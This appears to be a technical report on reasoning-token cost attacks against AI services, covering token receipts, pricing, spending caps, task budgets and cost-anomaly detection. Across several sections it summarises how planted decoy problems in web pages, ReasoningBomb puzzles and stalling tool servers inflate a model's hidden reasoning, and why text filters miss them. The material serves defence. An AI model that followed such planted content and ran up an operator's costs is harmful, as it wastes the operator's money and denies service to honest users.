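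A provider shows that a receipt's token count is true by using either trusted hardware or a cryptographic proof. Proofs take time to generate, so TokenProv lets the provider commit to the data immediately and produce the proof only if there is an audit. In a test with eight calls, this cut the delay during use from 1.2 seconds to under 9 milliseconds. With ordinary signed receipts, the service ran at 94% to 107% of its normal speed. But a signature alone shows only that the provider made a claim, trusted hardware and proofs need the provider's cooperation, and even an accurate receipt can't show that the reasoning was necessary.

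Rerunning a request requires access to the same model, which is practical mainly when its weights are public. The rerun may also use a different number of tokens, because sampling is partly random. Chen and colleagues compared their audit with an existing method that checks a service against a trusted local copy of the model. The existing method was less accurate at finding lengthened answers, and its false alarm rate rose from 5% to 37% when the service used a standard instruction to be helpful. An auditor using that method would therefore need to know the provider's exact settings as well as its model.

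### Changing what customers pay for

Velasco and colleagues propose removing the reward for a higher token count by charging for visible text by the character, so that "Damascus" costs the same however the provider divides it into tokens. They prove that, among prices that add up token by token, only those proportional to the number of characters remove the incentive to misreport how text is divided. At four characters per token, $25 per million tokens would become $6.25 per million characters. A provider could keep its average profit margin, though it would earn more on some tokens than others. But customers can't count hidden characters either, and a provider could still make its answers longer.

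A provider could charge only for the visible answer and include the reasoning in the price. Then it would gain nothing from overstating the hidden count, but it would bear the risk of expensive questions. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web*, a study of a payment system for AI agents, *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (2026), proves that no price based on visible text alone can follow the true cost. If hidden and visible tokens cost the same to generate, the cost rises by a factor of at least

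$$1 + \frac{\text{hidden tokens}}{\text{visible tokens}}$$

With 20,000 reasoning tokens and a 300-token answer, the ratio of total tokens to answer tokens is about 68, the same as in the first price example. People who write prompts to prolong reasoning could then raise the provider's costs without paying for them.

A fixed price for each request has the same weakness, and it can also lead to too little reasoning. Feng and Stiller compare the cost of extra computation with the value of the better answers it produces. Suppose more reasoning costs 40 cents and raises the chance of a correct answer by 10 percentage points. If we ignore delays and the harm from wrong answers, the extra reasoning is worthwhile when a correct answer is worth more than $4 to the user. A provider that charges by the token may do the extra reasoning even when a correct answer is worth only $1, while one that charges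 a fixed price may skip it even when a correct answer is worth $20.

Pricing by result is meant to avoid both mistakes. Velasco and colleagues propose an auction in which providers bid a price and an expected level of quality for a type of task. The winner's payment depends on how much more value it offers than the runner-up, so extra reasoning is profitable only if it adds more value than it costs. They prove that this maximizes the total gain to users and providers. Users are guaranteed only the value of the second-best offer, so much of the gain may go to the winning provider. The auction also needs a reliable measure of quality, which is much easier to get for a mathematics problem or a program with tests than for business advice.

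## Budgets, caps and other limits on reasoning

As long as providers charge by the token, operators have to limit their own spending. They can set limits on a single request, a task, an account or a workspace. Narrower limits leave gaps that broader ones have to cover, and any of them can stop legitimate work that is hard.

### One request

Developers who use Claude can set max_tokens, a hard cap on everything the model generates in one request, including reasoning. They can also set an effort level, which Anthropic calls soft guidance. Lowering the effort level usually makes a request cheaper, but only the cap sets a maximum output charge. At Claude Fable 5.2's price of $40 per million output tokens, a cap of 16,000 tokens limits that charge to 64 cents. The cap doesn't cover input, so a long document still adds to the bill.

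OpenAI offers the same kind of cap, called max_output_tokens, and its effort levels are also only a guide. Some of its models also have a pro mode, which does more work on each request, and OpenAI charges for all of that work. Mode and effort are independent, so an operator that fixes the effort level but lets customers choose the mode hasn't controlled the cost.

A cap has to leave room for hard questions. OpenAI recommends initially reserving at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output, which would cost $1 at Fable 5.2's price. Even that can be too little, since the most expensive answer in Moon's test of Claude Fable 5 was correct and, judging by its cost, took about 40,000 tokens. But 25,000 tokens is more than 20 times what the models in the ReasoningBomb study used on a short factual question, so a cap high enough for hard questions still lets an attacker greatly inflate the reasoning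 on easy ones.

### When the cap cuts off the answer

A request that reaches its cap during reasoning still costs money and may return no answer, so an attacker can turn a cost attack into a loss of service.

Suppose an operator's ordinary requests each use 1,000 output tokens, which cost 4 cents, and the operator caps each request at 4,000. Someone then plants a decoy problem in a web page that many customers ask about. The decoy would add 7,000 reasoning tokens, roughly as many as OverThink's decoys added on o1.

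| What the operator's software does | Output tokens | Cost | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets no cap | 8,000 | 32 cents | Yes |
| Stops at 4,000 | 4,000 | 16 cents | No |
| Stops at 4,000 and retries twice | 12,000 | 48 cents | No |
| Stops at 4,000, then retries with a cap of 8,000 | 12,000 | 48 cents | Yes |

If the software stops after one attempt, the cap halves what the attack costs the operator, but nobody who asks about that page gets an answer. With automatic retries, the operator pays more than it would without a cap.

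When a response is truncated, Anthropic advises developers to raise the cap if the task needed the reasoning and to lower the effort level if it didn't. Lowering the effort level may not be enough during an attack, since OverThink's decoys would have pushed o1 past this cap even at low effort.

### One task with many tool calls

When Claude works through a task with tools, each request has its own max_tokens, so it doesn't limit the task as a whole. Suppose an agent normally needs five requests of 1,000 output tokens each, and its operator caps each request at 16,000 tokens and stops the agent after ten requests. The table uses Fable 5.2's prices and assumes that the model rereads all its earlier output with each request, with no discount for cached text. It leaves out the original prompt and the tool results.

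| Task | Output tokens | Tokens reread | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary: 5 requests of 1,000 tokens | 5,000 | 10,000 | $0.28 |
| Worst case: 10 requests of 16,000 | 160,000 | 720,000 | $12.16 |
| Worst case with half the cap: 10 requests of 8,000 | 80,000 | 360,000 | $6.08 |
| Worst case with half the requests: 5 requests of 16,000 | 80,000 | 160,000 | $4.48 |

An operator that assumed a worst case of 64 cents could pay 19 times as much. Halving the number of requests saves more than halving the cap, because it reduces the rereading more. However, a low step limit can stop an agent halfway through a large programming job, after the operator has paid for the first half.

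A budget for the whole task is meant to avoid such abrupt stops. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a feature that shows the model a running countdown of its remaining tokens, so that it can finish with a summary of its work. The budget is advisory, and Claude may exceed it when stopping would be more disruptive than finishing. It is therefore doubtful that the budget would protect against the tool server that Zhou and colleagues tested, which kept reporting that a job was still in progress.

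The budget also differs from the bill because it counts each piece of text once, even though the software resends the conversation with every request. In Anthropic's example, an agent makes three requests and uses 19,000 tokens of its budget, 15,000 for text it generates and 4,000 for tool results. The software sends about 20,800 input tokens. At Fable 5.2's prices, that comes to 77 cents. The gap widens in longer tasks. In the ten-request worst case above, the budget would count 160,000 tokens, while the operator would pay for 880,000.

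The smallest budget Anthropic accepts is 20,000 tokens, far more than a simple question needs. Each user message starts a new budget, so the feature doesn't limit a whole conversation. It is also unavailable in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

Software outside the model can enforce a firmer limit. Docker, which makes tools for packaging and running software, lets developers set a maximum cost for an agent. In a sample message from its documentation, the agent stops after using $0.0312 of a $0.0300 budget. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes cost limits that developers can set in their own code. If the software can measure a request's cost only when the request ends, a small overshoot is hard to avoid, so a cap on each request also limits how far a task can exceed its budget.

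The spending limits described in OpenAI's and Google's guides apply per month, not per task. Torii, a software-management company, likewise says that Google caps spending per billing period, while AWS can cap a single run. With any provider that reports token use, an operator can add up the counts and stop a task at a set limit. An attacker could still start many tasks. With a limit of $2 each, 2,500 tasks could cost $5,000.

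### One account

An account limit covers all those tasks together. OpenAI's *Spend limits* distinguishes alerts, which notify the operator while requests continue, from hard limits, which make further requests fail. An operator can set a monthly hard limit for the whole organisation or for one project. If a public chatbot has its own project and limit, an attack on it can't use up the money for the company's other products.

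Operators need to check whether their limit blocks requests or only sends alerts, because OpenAI has changed this more than once. In May 2024 its new project limits rejected requests over the limit, which Willison (2024) welcomed as protection against "accidental bankruptcy". The OpenAI developer forum thread *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project* quotes a description of a project budget that only sent alerts. According to Torii, OpenAI removed hard limits earlier in 2026 and restored them on 22 July.

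Even a hard limit doesn't stop spending immediately. OpenAI warns that spending can go slightly over the limit before it takes effect. Google's *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* gives a delay of about ten minutes, and the customer pays for anything spent in the meantime. At the rate strangers spent Rod Danan's money through an exposed key, ten minutes would have cost about $3,400. Google Cloud advises customers to set the cap slightly below the most they can afford.

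A cap described in Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* applies to only one service in one project, so an operator with several projects needs several caps. Each cap is based on estimated costs before discounts.

Customers have reported being charged beyond their spending limits and being blocked before reaching them. In *~500$ in unauthorized Gemini API charges from a Vite-built client bundle*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user with a €600 monthly limit reports charges of €1,006.55. Another user, in *429 RESOURCE_EXHAUSTED “monthly spending cap exceeded” despite cap set to ¥20,000* (2026), reports that Google blocked requests after ¥9,089 of use. These are individual complaints, so they don't show how common either problem is.

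An account limit that works as intended can still take the product offline. An attacker who uses up a $5,000 monthly limit on the third day leaves honest customers without service until the operator raises the limit or the month ends. On Google Cloud, the block stays in place until someone lifts it by hand, according to IT Brief UK. Alerts at lower spending levels give the operator some time to decide what to do, if the attack is slow enough.

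### One workspace

When a company buys ChatGPT for its employees, they share a budget, so one heavy user or one stolen login could use up everyone's credits. OpenAI's *Manage usage limits and overages in ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu* describes a monthly limit for each person, which guards against this, and a separate cap on the workspace's spending. Without the cap, many people who each stay within their own limit could still produce a large bill.

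Some of the settings are easy to misread. Under credit-based billing, the workspace has no cap on extra charges unless its owner sets one. Choosing "No limit" for that cap leaves extra charges uncapped, but choosing it for a group of users gives them the workspace's default limit. An employee in several groups gets the highest of the groups' limits, unless an administrator has set an individual limit. Spending through OpenAI's developer service doesn't count towards the ChatGPT budget.

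A task may finish slightly over a personal limit because OpenAI can't always determine its cost until it ends. Giving everyone the same limit is a larger risk to honest work because it restricts people with difficult jobs the most. An engineer may need far more reasoning than a colleague who drafts emails, so OpenAI lets administrators set higher limits for groups or individuals.

Google Cloud offers a project-level limit that covers its Gemini Enterprise app, agent platform and coding tools together. Switching between these products within the project therefore doesn't avoid the limit, but an expensive coding agent could use it up and stop colleagues' extra use of the app.

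### What happens at the limit

Refusing further requests is the surest way to stop spending, but there are gentler options.

| Fallback | Effect on cost | Effect on honest hard work |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper model | Lowers the price per token, though the model may use more tokens | Weaker answers |
| Lower effort | Usually reduces reasoning, without fixing a maximum | Weaker answers on some tasks |
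| Queue | Delays spending, and saves money only if some requests never run | Slower answers |
| Human approval | Stops spending if the person refuses | A wait, then the full answer if the person agrees |

When subscribers to ChatGPT's $200 Pro plan reach their weekly GPT-6 Pro limit, OpenAI switches them to a cheaper model. For other reasoning limits, OpenAI says only that ChatGPT may continue with another available model. The user keeps getting answers, and OpenAI's cost per message presumably falls.

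Enterprise customers could apply a similar fallback before they reached any limit. When GPT-5.5 was current, a setting in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu* redirected automatic reasoning to a smaller model, Thinking mini. That model used no credits, so no question could run down the company's credits by triggering reasoning automatically. Employees could still select the larger model manually if the workspace allowed it. This looks like a good compromise for ordinary office use, although people who didn't know about the setting would have got the smaller model on hard questions too.

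Lowering the reasoning effort lets an operator keep the same model, but the setting has a minimum. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, for example, reject requests to turn reasoning off completely. Queues help a provider with overloaded servers more than an operator who pays by the token, because the operator still pays for every request that eventually runs.

Human approval is the best fallback when a task is expensive enough to justify a person's time. In ChatGPT Enterprise, employees can ask for a higher limit, and an administrator can grant it permanently or only until the end of the current period. If the decision takes three minutes of someone's time at $40 an hour, it costs $2, as much as 50,000 output tokens from Fable 5.2. Spending $2 to stop a runaway agent is worthwhile, but an operator would lose money by reviewing every 20-cent request this way.

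### Letting outside text lower effort but never raise it

A different kind of limit controls who can change the effort level. The operator could let a web page or tool result reduce the level but never increase it. Write $e_{\text{trusted}}$ for the level that the software would choose from the operator's settings and the user's question alone, and $e_{\text{all}}$ for the level it would choose after also reading the outside text. The rule is then

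$$e = \min(e_{\text{trusted}},\, e_{\text{all}})$$

If the question calls for low effort, a page full of difficult mathematics must not raise the request to high effort. The software that sets the effort level has to enforce this rule, since an instruction in the prompt doesn't guarantee that the model will comply.

The rule appears to be untested, as does Kumar and colleagues' stricter version, in which outside text has no effect on the level. The main review of defences, by Zhang and colleagues, doesn't describe a test of either.

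The rule would probably help only partly, because a decoy can still prolong reasoning within the chosen level. It does nothing about users who write costly prompts themselves, because it treats their questions as trusted. It also creates a new risk, because a malicious page could lower the effort spent on a question that needs careful reasoning. An operator could prevent this by setting a minimum level for important tasks.

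### OWASP's advice on "Unbounded Consumption"

OWASP, the software-security non-profit, covers these risks in its list of the ten main threats to language-model applications. Its entry, *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, makes 15 recommendations. The most relevant are to limit the size of inputs, the number of requests from each source and the number of actions an agent can take or queue. OWASP also advises operators to set timeouts, monitor resource use and keep part of the service running under heavy load. Several other recommendations, such as watermarking outputs, mainly address model theft.

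This advice only partly suits reasoning models. A short puzzle from ReasoningBomb would pass any sensible limit on input size and count as a single request, however much reasoning it caused. A timeout would cut off some of that reasoning, but the 15 recommendations include no explicit cap on output tokens or spending.

The next edition, which OWASP (2026) published in August, goes further. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) summarises the change as a shift from denial of service to cost asymmetry, where an attacker spends almost nothing to cause expensive computation. The new entry calls for controls that count tokens, spending caps and circuit breakers that halt an agent. It also keeps older advice such as request quotas and restricted access to networks and services, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

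"Unbounded Consumption" rose from tenth place to sixth in this edition. According to Invicti, practitioners' votes made up three-quarters of each score and recorded incidents a quarter, so the rise doesn't measure how often such attacks happen.

### Training models to stop earlier

Operators would need these limits less if models stopped reasoning once they had done enough, but models often continue past that point. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhu and Li, 2025), a survey of methods for shortening reasoning, describes a finding that the first solution a model reaches is usually correct and that later checks add little accuracy. Some training methods reward the model for shorter reasoning, and others teach it to skip reasoning on easy questions.

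The savings can be large, as with the router version of Qwen3.5-9B in HRBench. In Wang and colleagues' study of hybrid thinking, better training nearly halved the output with reasoning off and didn't reduce accuracy. But that result concerns school-level problems and leaked reasoning, so it doesn't show that a model can halve its reasoning on hard problems without losing accuracy.

The way researchers score these methods can hide the accuracy cost. One measure that Zhu and Li describe is

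$$\frac{A^2}{T}$$

where $A$ is average accuracy and $T$ is average reasoning length. Squaring the accuracy is meant to discourage indiscriminate cuts. But in HRBench, turning reasoning off in gpt-oss-20B cut its output by about 96% and its correct answers by a third. Using total output for $T$, that improves the score about 11-fold. An operator for whom wrong answers are expensive should therefore look at accuracy and length separately.

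It's also unclear how much this training helps against attacks. Zhang and colleagues found that most methods aim to save tokens in normal use, and that defences for agents remain largely unexplored. A model that has learned to answer easy questions quickly may still spend a long time on a puzzle that looks hard. Some systems target runaway output directly, for instance by detecting repetitive patterns inside the model and stopping generation. They are better suited to loops than to overthinking, where the model may never repeat itself.

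## Detecting unusual cost escalation

Caps limit what an attack can cost, but an operator can lose money for months without reaching one. If a service normally spends $3,000 a month and has a monthly cap of $5,000, an attacker could add $1,500 every month and the service would keep running. The operator has to know what the same work used to cost to notice the increase.

### What each party can see

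The provider can read the reasoning as the model generates it and compare many accounts, but it usually doesn't know what an operator's customers wanted or whether they got it. The operator knows its customers, tools and documents, but usually sees only a count of the reasoning tokens, perhaps with a summary. People who use the finished product often see neither the count nor a summary.

The operator can therefore best connect a rise in cost with its cause. In *Persistent Billable State*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) studied tool results that stay in an agent's conversation, so that the operator pays for them again with every later call. They reported the problem to the maintainers of MCP's Python software, who replied that the application running the agent is responsible for limiting what goes back to the model.

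In a streamed response, which arrives piece by piece, the count of reasoning tokens comes only at the end, so an operator that wants to stop a request while it is running needs another signal. The length of a reasoning summary is no guide to the cost, because Anthropic bills for Claude's full reasoning even if the operator receives only a summary or nothing at all. The simplest signal is elapsed time. On the small model in the earlier timing example, a minute without an answer would mean roughly 10,000 reasoning tokens. A busy server also delays answers, so a long wait is a reason to check the request but doesn't prove that the model is reasoning too much.

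*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) warns that a stream may never deliver its final usage count if the operator's software cancels it. If the software cancels slow requests, a log that relies on those counts could omit some of the most expensive ones. The operator can record an estimate for each cancelled request based on elapsed time and correct it when the provider's bill arrives.

### What to log

| What to record | Why it helps |
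|---|---|
| Model, reasoning mode and effort level | Each can change the cost |
| Who or what caused a switch | Separates a user's choice from a decision by a router or the provider |
| Input, cached input, reasoning and answer tokens | Different attacks raise different counts |
| Elapsed time and cancellations | Covers requests with no final count |
| Number and order of tool calls, including retries | Reveals loops |
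| Web pages, files and tools that supplied text | Connects expensive requests that share a source |
| Account, session and API key | Shows whose requests became more expensive |
| Whether the task succeeded | Separates useful spending from waste |

Most of these fields are numbers or labels, so an operator can keep them for months without storing everything its customers write.

An agent's claim that it finished a task is weak evidence that it did. Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy*, propose checking the business's records, such as the status of an order. They also send every model and tool call through a single gateway that records input and output tokens, including those used for retries, in one ledger. Success doesn't rule out an attack, because the agent may waste a lot of money while completing the task.

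Combined totals can hide unusual costs even when the log is complete. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of three agents that together cost $22,500 a month, or an average of five cents per query. An alert set at $25,000 a month would miss 1,000 unusually expensive queries within that total. The paper suggests an alert at five cents per query, but that is the average cost in the example, so it would probably go off for many ordinary queries. A separate threshold for each type of task would be more useful.

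Counting tokens takes almost no computation, but using another model as a monitor can take a lot. Khan describes a monitoring component that used up to two million tokens in a single call.

### Measures and baselines

Three measures cover most of what an operator needs: reasoning tokens for each type of task, the share of requests that use the expensive mode or model, and the cost per successful task. The last of these is

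$$\frac{\text{total cost of all attempts}}{\text{number of successful tasks}}$$

If 1,000 tasks cost $200 and 800 succeed, each success costs 25 cents. Suppose the operator then sets a tight cap, which lowers the bill to $150 but lets only 500 tasks succeed. Each success now costs 30 cents, despite the lower bill.

Answer tokens need their own baseline because some attacks, such as the decoys planted in coding agents' files, can lengthen ordinary output more than reasoning.

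A baseline is a record of normal use, which varies a lot. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models four times each on 500 programming problems. For the same model and problem, the most expensive run typically used about twice as many tokens as the cheapest, and could use up to 30 times as many. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) found a typical ratio of about 2.5 for input tokens over ten runs. The two results are consistent, because a larger set of runs is more likely to include an extreme one. A task that costs twice as much as last time is therefore not good evidence of an attack.

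It's also hard to predict how many tokens a task should use. Experts had rated the difficulty of the 500 problems, and Bai and colleagues found that 6.7% of those rated at under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour. The models' predictions of their own token use had a correlation of at most 0.39 with actual use and were systematically too low. An operator therefore has to set its baseline from past runs of similar tasks. It also needs a new baseline whenever it changes models, because token use can differ greatly between them. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, used over 1.5 million more tokens on average than GPT-5 on the same problems.

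Averages are a poor basis for alerts because response lengths are heavy-tailed, with a few responses far longer than the rest. *Robust Length Prediction* (2026) discusses this pattern as a problem for predicting length. In Moon's test, a few such responses made the average cost about twice the median. Percentiles, such as the 99th (the level that 99% of past requests stayed below), are less sensitive to these long responses.

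About 1% of ordinary requests will exceed the 99th percentile, so a service with 10,000 requests a day would get about 100 alerts even if nothing was wrong. Counting these requests by account works better. An account with 100 ordinary requests should have about one above the 99th percentile, and the chance of eight or more is only about one in 100,000 if the requests are independent.

### Small rises that persist

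Some attacks never produce an extreme request but make everything slightly more expensive. A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, can catch this by adding up small differences from normal over time:

$$z_t = \frac{x_t - \mu}{\sigma}, \qquad W_t = \max(0,\; W_{t-1} + z_t - k)$$

Here $x_t$ is the measure on day $t$, $\mu$ is its normal average and $\sigma$ is its standard deviation. The test ignores differences smaller than $k$. The total $W_t$ starts at zero, never falls below it, and sets off an alarm when it reaches a chosen level $h$.

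Suppose each successful task normally costs 25 cents, with a day-to-day standard deviation of 2 cents, and the operator chooses $k = 0.5$ and $h = 4$. If the cost rises to 27 cents and stays there, $z_t$ is 1, so the total grows by 0.5 a day and the alarm goes off on the eighth day. An alert set at three standard deviations above normal, or 31 cents, would never go off. A single day at 29 cents adds 1.5 to the total, which three normal days then cancel out.

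*Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) also uses CUSUM because it can ignore brief spikes, though the paper applies it to unusual stretches of text within a prompt rather than to rising costs. CUSUM is a standard tool in quality control. ISO's *Control charts*, an international standard for the method, covers service measures as well as factory processes. In an example from JMP's *CUSUM and EWMA Control Charts*, the first 35 observations set the baseline, the average shifts at the 36th, and the chart detects the change at the 43rd.

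*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the choice of alarm level as a trade-off between false alarms and delay. With the settings above, the test would give a false alarm about once a year if daily costs were independent and normally distributed. An operator that ran it separately for 200 customers would get about four a week. Raising $h$ would reduce these but give an attacker more time. If the service completes 10,000 tasks a day, the two-cent rise costs $200 a day, so the operator has lost $1,600 by the eighth day.

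Real costs also follow weekly patterns and jump when a product changes, which would cause more false alarms than this calculation suggests. An operator can reduce these false alarms by comparing each Monday's costs with those of earlier Mondays and starting a new baseline after a planned change.

### An account that keeps reaching the strong model

Suppose a router normally sends 20% of requests to the strong model, but 40 of one account's 50 requests go there. The expected number is 10, and if the requests are independent, the standard deviation is

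$$\sqrt{50 \times 0.2 \times 0.8} \approx 2.8$$

The account is more than ten standard deviations above normal. The probability of a result at least this high by chance is less than one in a billion billion.

The calculation shows that the 20% baseline doesn't fit this account, but not why. The account might belong to an attacker or to a mathematics teacher who asks hard questions.

The requests may not be independent, either. If all 50 came from five conversations, each on one subject, the router might in effect have made only five separate decisions, four of them for the strong model. The probability of four or more out of five is about one in 150. Among 1,000 such accounts, about seven would look this suspicious by chance.

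Smaller differences are much more common. About 3% of accounts with 50 independent requests would have at least 16 of them sent to the strong model by chance, so an operator with 10,000 such accounts and an alarm threshold of 16 would get about 300 false alarms.

### Why most alarms can be wrong

Attackers are probably a small minority of users, so even an accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a provider has a million accounts, 1,000 of which belong to attackers, and its detector catches 95% of attackers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag 950 attackers' accounts and 9,990 others, so only about 9% of the flagged accounts would belong to attackers.

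| | Accounts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 1,000 | 950 |
| Honest customers | 999,000 | 9,990 |

Only 950 of the 10,940 alarms, or about 9%, are correct. If the provider automatically closed every flagged account, it would lose about ten honest customers for each attacker it removed.

Having a person check each alarm would also be expensive. If each check cost $2, as three minutes did in the earlier example of human approval, the provider would spend $21,880, or $23 for each attacker it found. The checks make sense only if an average attacker costs the provider more than $23.

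A second test can help a lot if its errors are unrelated to those of the first. If it also has the same error rates, about 900 attackers and 100 honest customers would remain after both tests, so about 90% of the alarms would be correct and finding each attacker would cost just over $2. But two measures of heavy use, such as reasoning tokens and the share of requests sent to the strong model, would often flag the same honest heavy users. A different kind of sign, such as many new accounts paid for with one card, would probably add more information.

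The figure of 1,000 attackers is an assumption. Zhang and colleagues studied the repeated billing of tool results but don't estimate how common such attacks are. There also seem to be no published measurements of what share of accounts deliberately prolong reasoning.

### Commercial alerts

Some security companies sell alerts for denial of wallet. Microsoft's *Alerts for AI services* describes one for large numbers of identical requests and another for request and response volumes that don't match past use. Palo Alto Networks' *Potential denial of wallet abusing AI services* describes an alert for spikes in requests, with a 30-day training period to establish what is normal. Datadog's *Azure AI service high volume of chat requests* describes a similar rule, which is still in beta.

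These alerts would probably help against floods of requests and some uses of stolen keys. None of the descriptions mentions reasoning tokens, and each request can become more expensive even if the number of requests stays the same. In the earlier chatbot example, ReasoningBomb prompts more than doubled the daily cost without adding any requests. Microsoft's alert for unusual volumes might detect the longer responses, depending on how it measures volume. None of the three companies' descriptions gives a detection or false-alarm rate.

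### Why text filters miss natural prompts

Liu and colleagues tested whether filters could detect ReasoningBomb and other attacks on Qwen3-32B from the text of the prompt or response. One filter measured how unexpected the prompt's wording was. Another used GPT-4o to assess whether the prompt seemed intended to cause excessive reasoning. A third used GPT-4o to assess only the first 2,000 tokens of each response, because by the end of the response the computation would already have been spent. The table gives the share of attacks that each filter flagged.

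| Prompts | Flagged from the prompt | Flagged from the response | Flagged by either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 problems | 0% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| AutoDoS, an attack with very long prompts | 100% | 13.3% | 100% |
| Engorgio, an attack with nonsense text | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| OverThink | 10.0% | 2.0% | 10.0% |
| ReasoningBomb, 512-token version | 0.2% | 1.3% | 1.6% |

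The filters worked well on text that looked strange, but flagged ReasoningBomb about as rarely as they flagged honest competition problems. A ReasoningBomb prompt is a readable puzzle that an honest person might also send, and its wording may not reveal how much computation the model will use to answer it. A filter that reads only one prompt therefore can't reliably distinguish a student from someone trying to run up a bill. The account's behavior over many requests, and the cost of those requests, may be more informative.

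A detector for one specific kind of altered text can do much better, as RerouteGuard did with text that steers a router. This approach doesn't work on ordinary puzzles because they contain no added text to find.

### Measuring growth instead of reading text

An operator can also watch how quickly the cost grows, without analysing what the text means. Zhang and colleagues' detector compares the input size of each model call with that of the previous one. It stops the agent if the input suddenly grows by a large amount, either in absolute terms or relative to the first call. They combined this rule with limits on total input, the number of tool calls and total spending.

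The full set of limits stopped all 41 attacks replayed from recordings, at each of three levels of strictness. At the middle level, the growth rule wrongly stopped two of 1,050 normal runs, or 0.19%. A plain limit of 20,000 input tokens also stopped the replayed attacks and caused no false alarms, but it let through 26% of the attack, compared with 5% for a slightly adjusted version of the growth rule.

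The 0.19% rate is less certain than 1,050 runs might suggest, since they consist of the same 210 scenarios repeated on five setups.

The other limits interfered much more with legitimate work. A fixed limit on consecutive tool calls stopped all 60 of the longer legitimate tasks, which needed 8 to 12 steps. When the limit applied only if the input was also growing suspiciously, it stopped none of them, but a separate spending limit of 10 cents still stopped seven.

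The live tests are useful because the recorded attacks couldn't adapt to the detector. In 25 live attack sessions, the limits stopped 23 before the next model call, and an existing limit on message size stopped the other two. Attacks that grow slowly can avoid triggering the growth rule, so the other limits are necessary.

This method suits attacks that add text to an agent's conversation. But a decoy that causes long hidden reasoning within one request may not enlarge the next input. The spending limit would apply to that cost, but only after the request had finished.

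Few public tools seem to include such protection. Zhang and colleagues inspected the full code of 95 randomly chosen projects that provide or connect MCP tools, and found at least one relevant safeguard in 17 and a cost limit in only one. Some operators may have added limits elsewhere in their systems, which this inspection would have missed.

### Signals only the provider has

A provider can use information from inside the model while it is still reasoning. *OUTLETS* (2026) describes a system that keeps updating its estimate of how many tokens remain. If the first estimate was 2,000 tokens and the model has already generated 8,000 without nearing an end, the provider can give other requests priority or look more closely at this one. The paper aims to schedule work on servers, so it doesn't show how well the method would separate attacks from hard questions.

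*ROM* (2026) tries to detect needless reasoning from the model's internal states. It defines overthinking as anything the model generates after its first correct solution that doesn't improve the answer. This definition suits a model that keeps checking a finished sum, but it fits some attacks poorly. If an attacker supplies a puzzle with no solution, the model never reaches a correct one, so none of its reasoning counts as overthinking.

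Zhang and colleagues point out in their survey of resource consumption threats that the field has no standard way to evaluate attacks and defences. They recommend measuring effects on the model, the hardware and the service together. Until researchers test detectors on the same traffic, it will be hard to say whether a provider's internal signals are much better than an operator's token counts. False-alarm rates from live services would be especially useful, but none appear to have been published for detectors of excessive reasoning.

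### Finding the cause

Very different problems can produce the same rise in cost. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) lists misconfiguration, attacks and abnormal model behaviour as possible causes of a sudden surge in tokens. A useful first step is to split the bill into parts:

$$\text{cost} = \text{requests} \times \text{tokens per request} \times \text{price per token}$$

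Suppose an operator handles 100,000 requests a day, with an average of 200 output tokens per request. At $25 per million output tokens, it pays $500 a day for output. If that bill rises to $650 while the number of requests and the price stay the same, the average must have risen to 260 tokens.

Vaguer instructions could explain a rise in costs. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) reports that cutting a detailed description of a coding task down to plain prose raised token use by 29.7%, with an increase on every task tested. But a decoy problem on a single web page could have the same effect on the bill. If the decoy adds 7,000 tokens to each request that reads the page, 857 such requests a day would add $150.

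Vaguer instructions make most requests somewhat longer, whereas the decoy makes fewer than 1% of requests 36 times as long and leaves the rest unchanged. Neither the median nor the 99th percentile would reveal the decoy, because both would fall among ordinary requests. Grouping the log by source would make the altered page obvious.

| Possible cause | Typical signs | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Costly prompts | A few accounts send short questions that take very long reasoning | Compare these accounts with others that do similar work |
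| Altered content or tool | Unrelated accounts share one source | Repeat the task without that source |
| Harder work | Use rises along with useful results, often after a new feature or customer | Read a sample of requests and ask the customer |
| Changed default | A sudden rise across many accounts | Compare model names, effort levels and release dates |
| Software loop | The same call or error keeps returning | Follow one task step by step |
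| Stolen credentials | New locations, models or working hours | Look for use that the operator's own software didn't log |
| Billing error | The bill rises but logged use doesn't | Recalculate the bill from token counts and prices |

The operator should compare its log with the provider's bill early on. Someone who has stolen a key can send requests straight to the provider, and those requests appear on the bill but not in the operator's log. A wrong price or missing records of cancelled requests can cause a similar mismatch. The provider's record of where requests came from may help distinguish these causes. Microsoft has a separate alert for changes in network addresses, login methods and the software that sends the requests. If the provider overstates the reasoning tokens in each response, the log and the bill will still agree, so the operator would need one of the audits described earlier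 to detect it.

Software faults can also raise costs, so they are worth checking for before accusing a customer. Khan collected 63 confirmed cases of overspending from public reports about open-source agent software between 2023 and 2026. The full collection has 110 entries because it includes related reports, such as requests for missing budget controls. Repeated retries are the largest group, with 27 entries, and another 22 concern faulty or missing cost information. Khan chose projects partly because people had reported such problems, so these numbers don't show how common the problems are. But the entries about cost information are a reason to check whether the cost figures themselves are right.

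An agent can loop without repeating exactly the same actions. Bai and colleagues found that agents repeatedly viewed and edited the same files more often in their more expensive runs, without a matching improvement in results. An agent can waste money this way without any attack or software fault.

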